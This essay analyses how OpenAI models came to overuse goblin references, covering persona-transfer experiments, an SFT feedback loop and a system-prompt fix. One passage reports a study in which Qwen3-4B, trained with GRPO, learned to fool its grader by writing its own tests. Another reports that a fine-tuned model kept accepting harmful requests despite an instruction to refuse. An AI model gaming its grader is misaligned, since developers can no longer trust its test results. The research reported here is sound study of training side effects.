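Two rates can rise by the same proportion and still differ greatly in size. With invented figures, goblins might go from appearing in 2% of answers to 20% with the Nerdy prompt, and from 0.03% to 0.3% without it. Both rates rise tenfold, but a user without the Nerdy personality would still rarely see a goblin mentioned. If the model had learned to mention goblins only when given the prompt, the second rate would have stayed flat. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from the Nerdy training to everything else.

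Another cause acting on all of the model's answers, such as a second reward that favoured whimsy, could have produced the same parallel rise. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would test this, but OpenAI does not report doing so.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of transfer in open models in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They had Qwen3-4B mention a goblin in every answer to thousands of ordinary requests, then used SFT to train models on those answers under a fixed system prompt that didn't ask for goblins. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers with that prompt and 39% with other prompts. When the training prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, goblins appeared mostly with that prompt, at a rate 62 percentage points higher than with other prompts.

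So a habit learned under a nerdy prompt doesn't automatically spread, but it did spread when the model had already learned it without that prompt. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it to do so again under a distinctive prompt. The table gives averages over three such prompts.

| Goblin training | Answers with goblins, distinctive prompt | Answers with goblins, other prompts |
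|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Distinctive prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then distinctive prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Goblins were almost absent under other prompts when the model was trained only under a distinctive prompt. Adding this training after the earlier training raised their share under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%.

Zhao and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model has a default persona, which influences its answers under every prompt, and narrower personas that particular prompts bring out. A habit learned in training would spread widely if the training changed the default persona. In support, they found that four habits tended to spread further when the training prompt affected the model's activations much as having no system prompt did. The correlation between this similarity and how far the habits spread averaged 0.72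 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B.

SFT on answers that all contain goblins is a much blunter method than a reward that slightly favours them. The same study also tested a reward, though for cheating, not style. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems, always with a system prompt that described the model as an expert programmer. The model could fool the grader by writing its own test. After training, it cheated on 50% of problems with that prompt, 42% with no system prompt and 54% with a prompt that told it not to cheat. A reward given under one prompt can therefore change behaviour under others, as OpenAI believes happened with the goblins.

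Developers may be able to prevent this. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the original model's answers when no system prompt was present. In the experiment with the "helpful assistant" prompt, the penalty cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 39% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61%.

### Goblins without the personality

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. The company attributes the drop to the personality's removal, so the drop reflects how many of the mentions had depended on the Nerdy prompt, and the model's underlying tendency to produce them may not have changed.

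GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data and attributes them to a feedback loop in which a reward makes playful answers more common, and some of those answers mention goblins. Developers then add answers the model wrote during training to the SFT data, and a model trained on that data becomes even more likely to mention goblins.

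Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and a round of rewarded training triples this to three in 1,000. SFT on a representative sample of the new answers preserves that rate, so the next model starts at about three in 1,000 even if developers have since removed the reward. If the reward is still there, another round triples the rate again, to nine in 1,000.

The loop could preserve a habit long after its original reward is gone. GPT-5.5 shows that the habit could outlast the personality OpenAI designed the reward for. It doesn't prove that the habit outlasted the reward itself, because GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI had found the cause, and OpenAI doesn't say whether that training used the Nerdy reward. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

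If the loop did carry the overuse of "goblin" into GPT-5.5, someone comparing that model's training stages would attribute it to SFT and miss the earlier reward. The same can happen with formatting.

The investigation turned up other overused creatures too, namely raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.

Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins too late to change how the model had been trained, so OpenAI added an instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction barred the model from ever talking about goblins, the other creatures it listed or any other animals unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

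The instruction hides the habit without removing it from the model's weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creature words back. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong post, quotes a statement from Arena, which runs the chatbot leaderboard. Arena gave GPT-5.5 no such instruction and published a chart of how often successive GPT models had used creature words on its site.

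An instruction may not even hide a trained habit completely. In another test by Zhao and colleagues, the original Qwen3-4B accepted no harmful requests. After they trained it to accept such requests, it accepted all of them. When a system prompt told it to refuse, it still accepted 26% of them.

### What access to the reward adds

The LessWrong post also shows how easily an outsider could have missed the cause. It describes about an hour of attempts, made before OpenAI published its explanation, to get five GPT models to mention goblins. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times. When asked what it would like to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure, it mentioned no goblins in ten attempts. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* treats these results as evidence against RLHF as the cause, arguing that a habit created by RLHF should have appeared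 in such tests.

Ten attempts are too few to reliably find a rare habit. If a model mentioned goblins in 5% of its answers, ten answers would contain none about 60% of the time. The prompts were also poorly suited to finding this habit. The Nerdy reward favoured playful writing and the goblins mostly appeared as metaphors, but a request for the name of an animal leaves little room for metaphor.

OpenAI had access to the reward, so it could check whether answers with goblins scored higher. Juzek and Ward had to use paid participants recruited online in place of Llama's labellers, and their result is compatible with no preference at all. The case that a reward caused the goblins is therefore much stronger than the case for "nuanced". The goblin case is also more specific than OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update a year earlier, in which the company named a likely reward but gave no comparison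 of scores.

Outsiders can check much less of OpenAI's account, however. Juzek and Ward published their pairs of abstracts and the output of their statistical model, so a reader can work out that the preference might be zero. OpenAI published percentages without the underlying counts, and gave no example of how the Nerdy reward scored two particular answers. Its account is internally consistent, but a reader has to trust that the company has not left out results that fit less well.

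Open models can show that such a mechanism is possible, but they may not share the habits of commercial ones. *Not X, but When* (2026) examines a Mandarin turn of phrase that commercial models used 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 in human writing. The researchers then looked for it in 12 open checkpoints, taken before and after SFT and in some cases after DPO. Ten of them used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, so there was little overuse to trace to any training stage.
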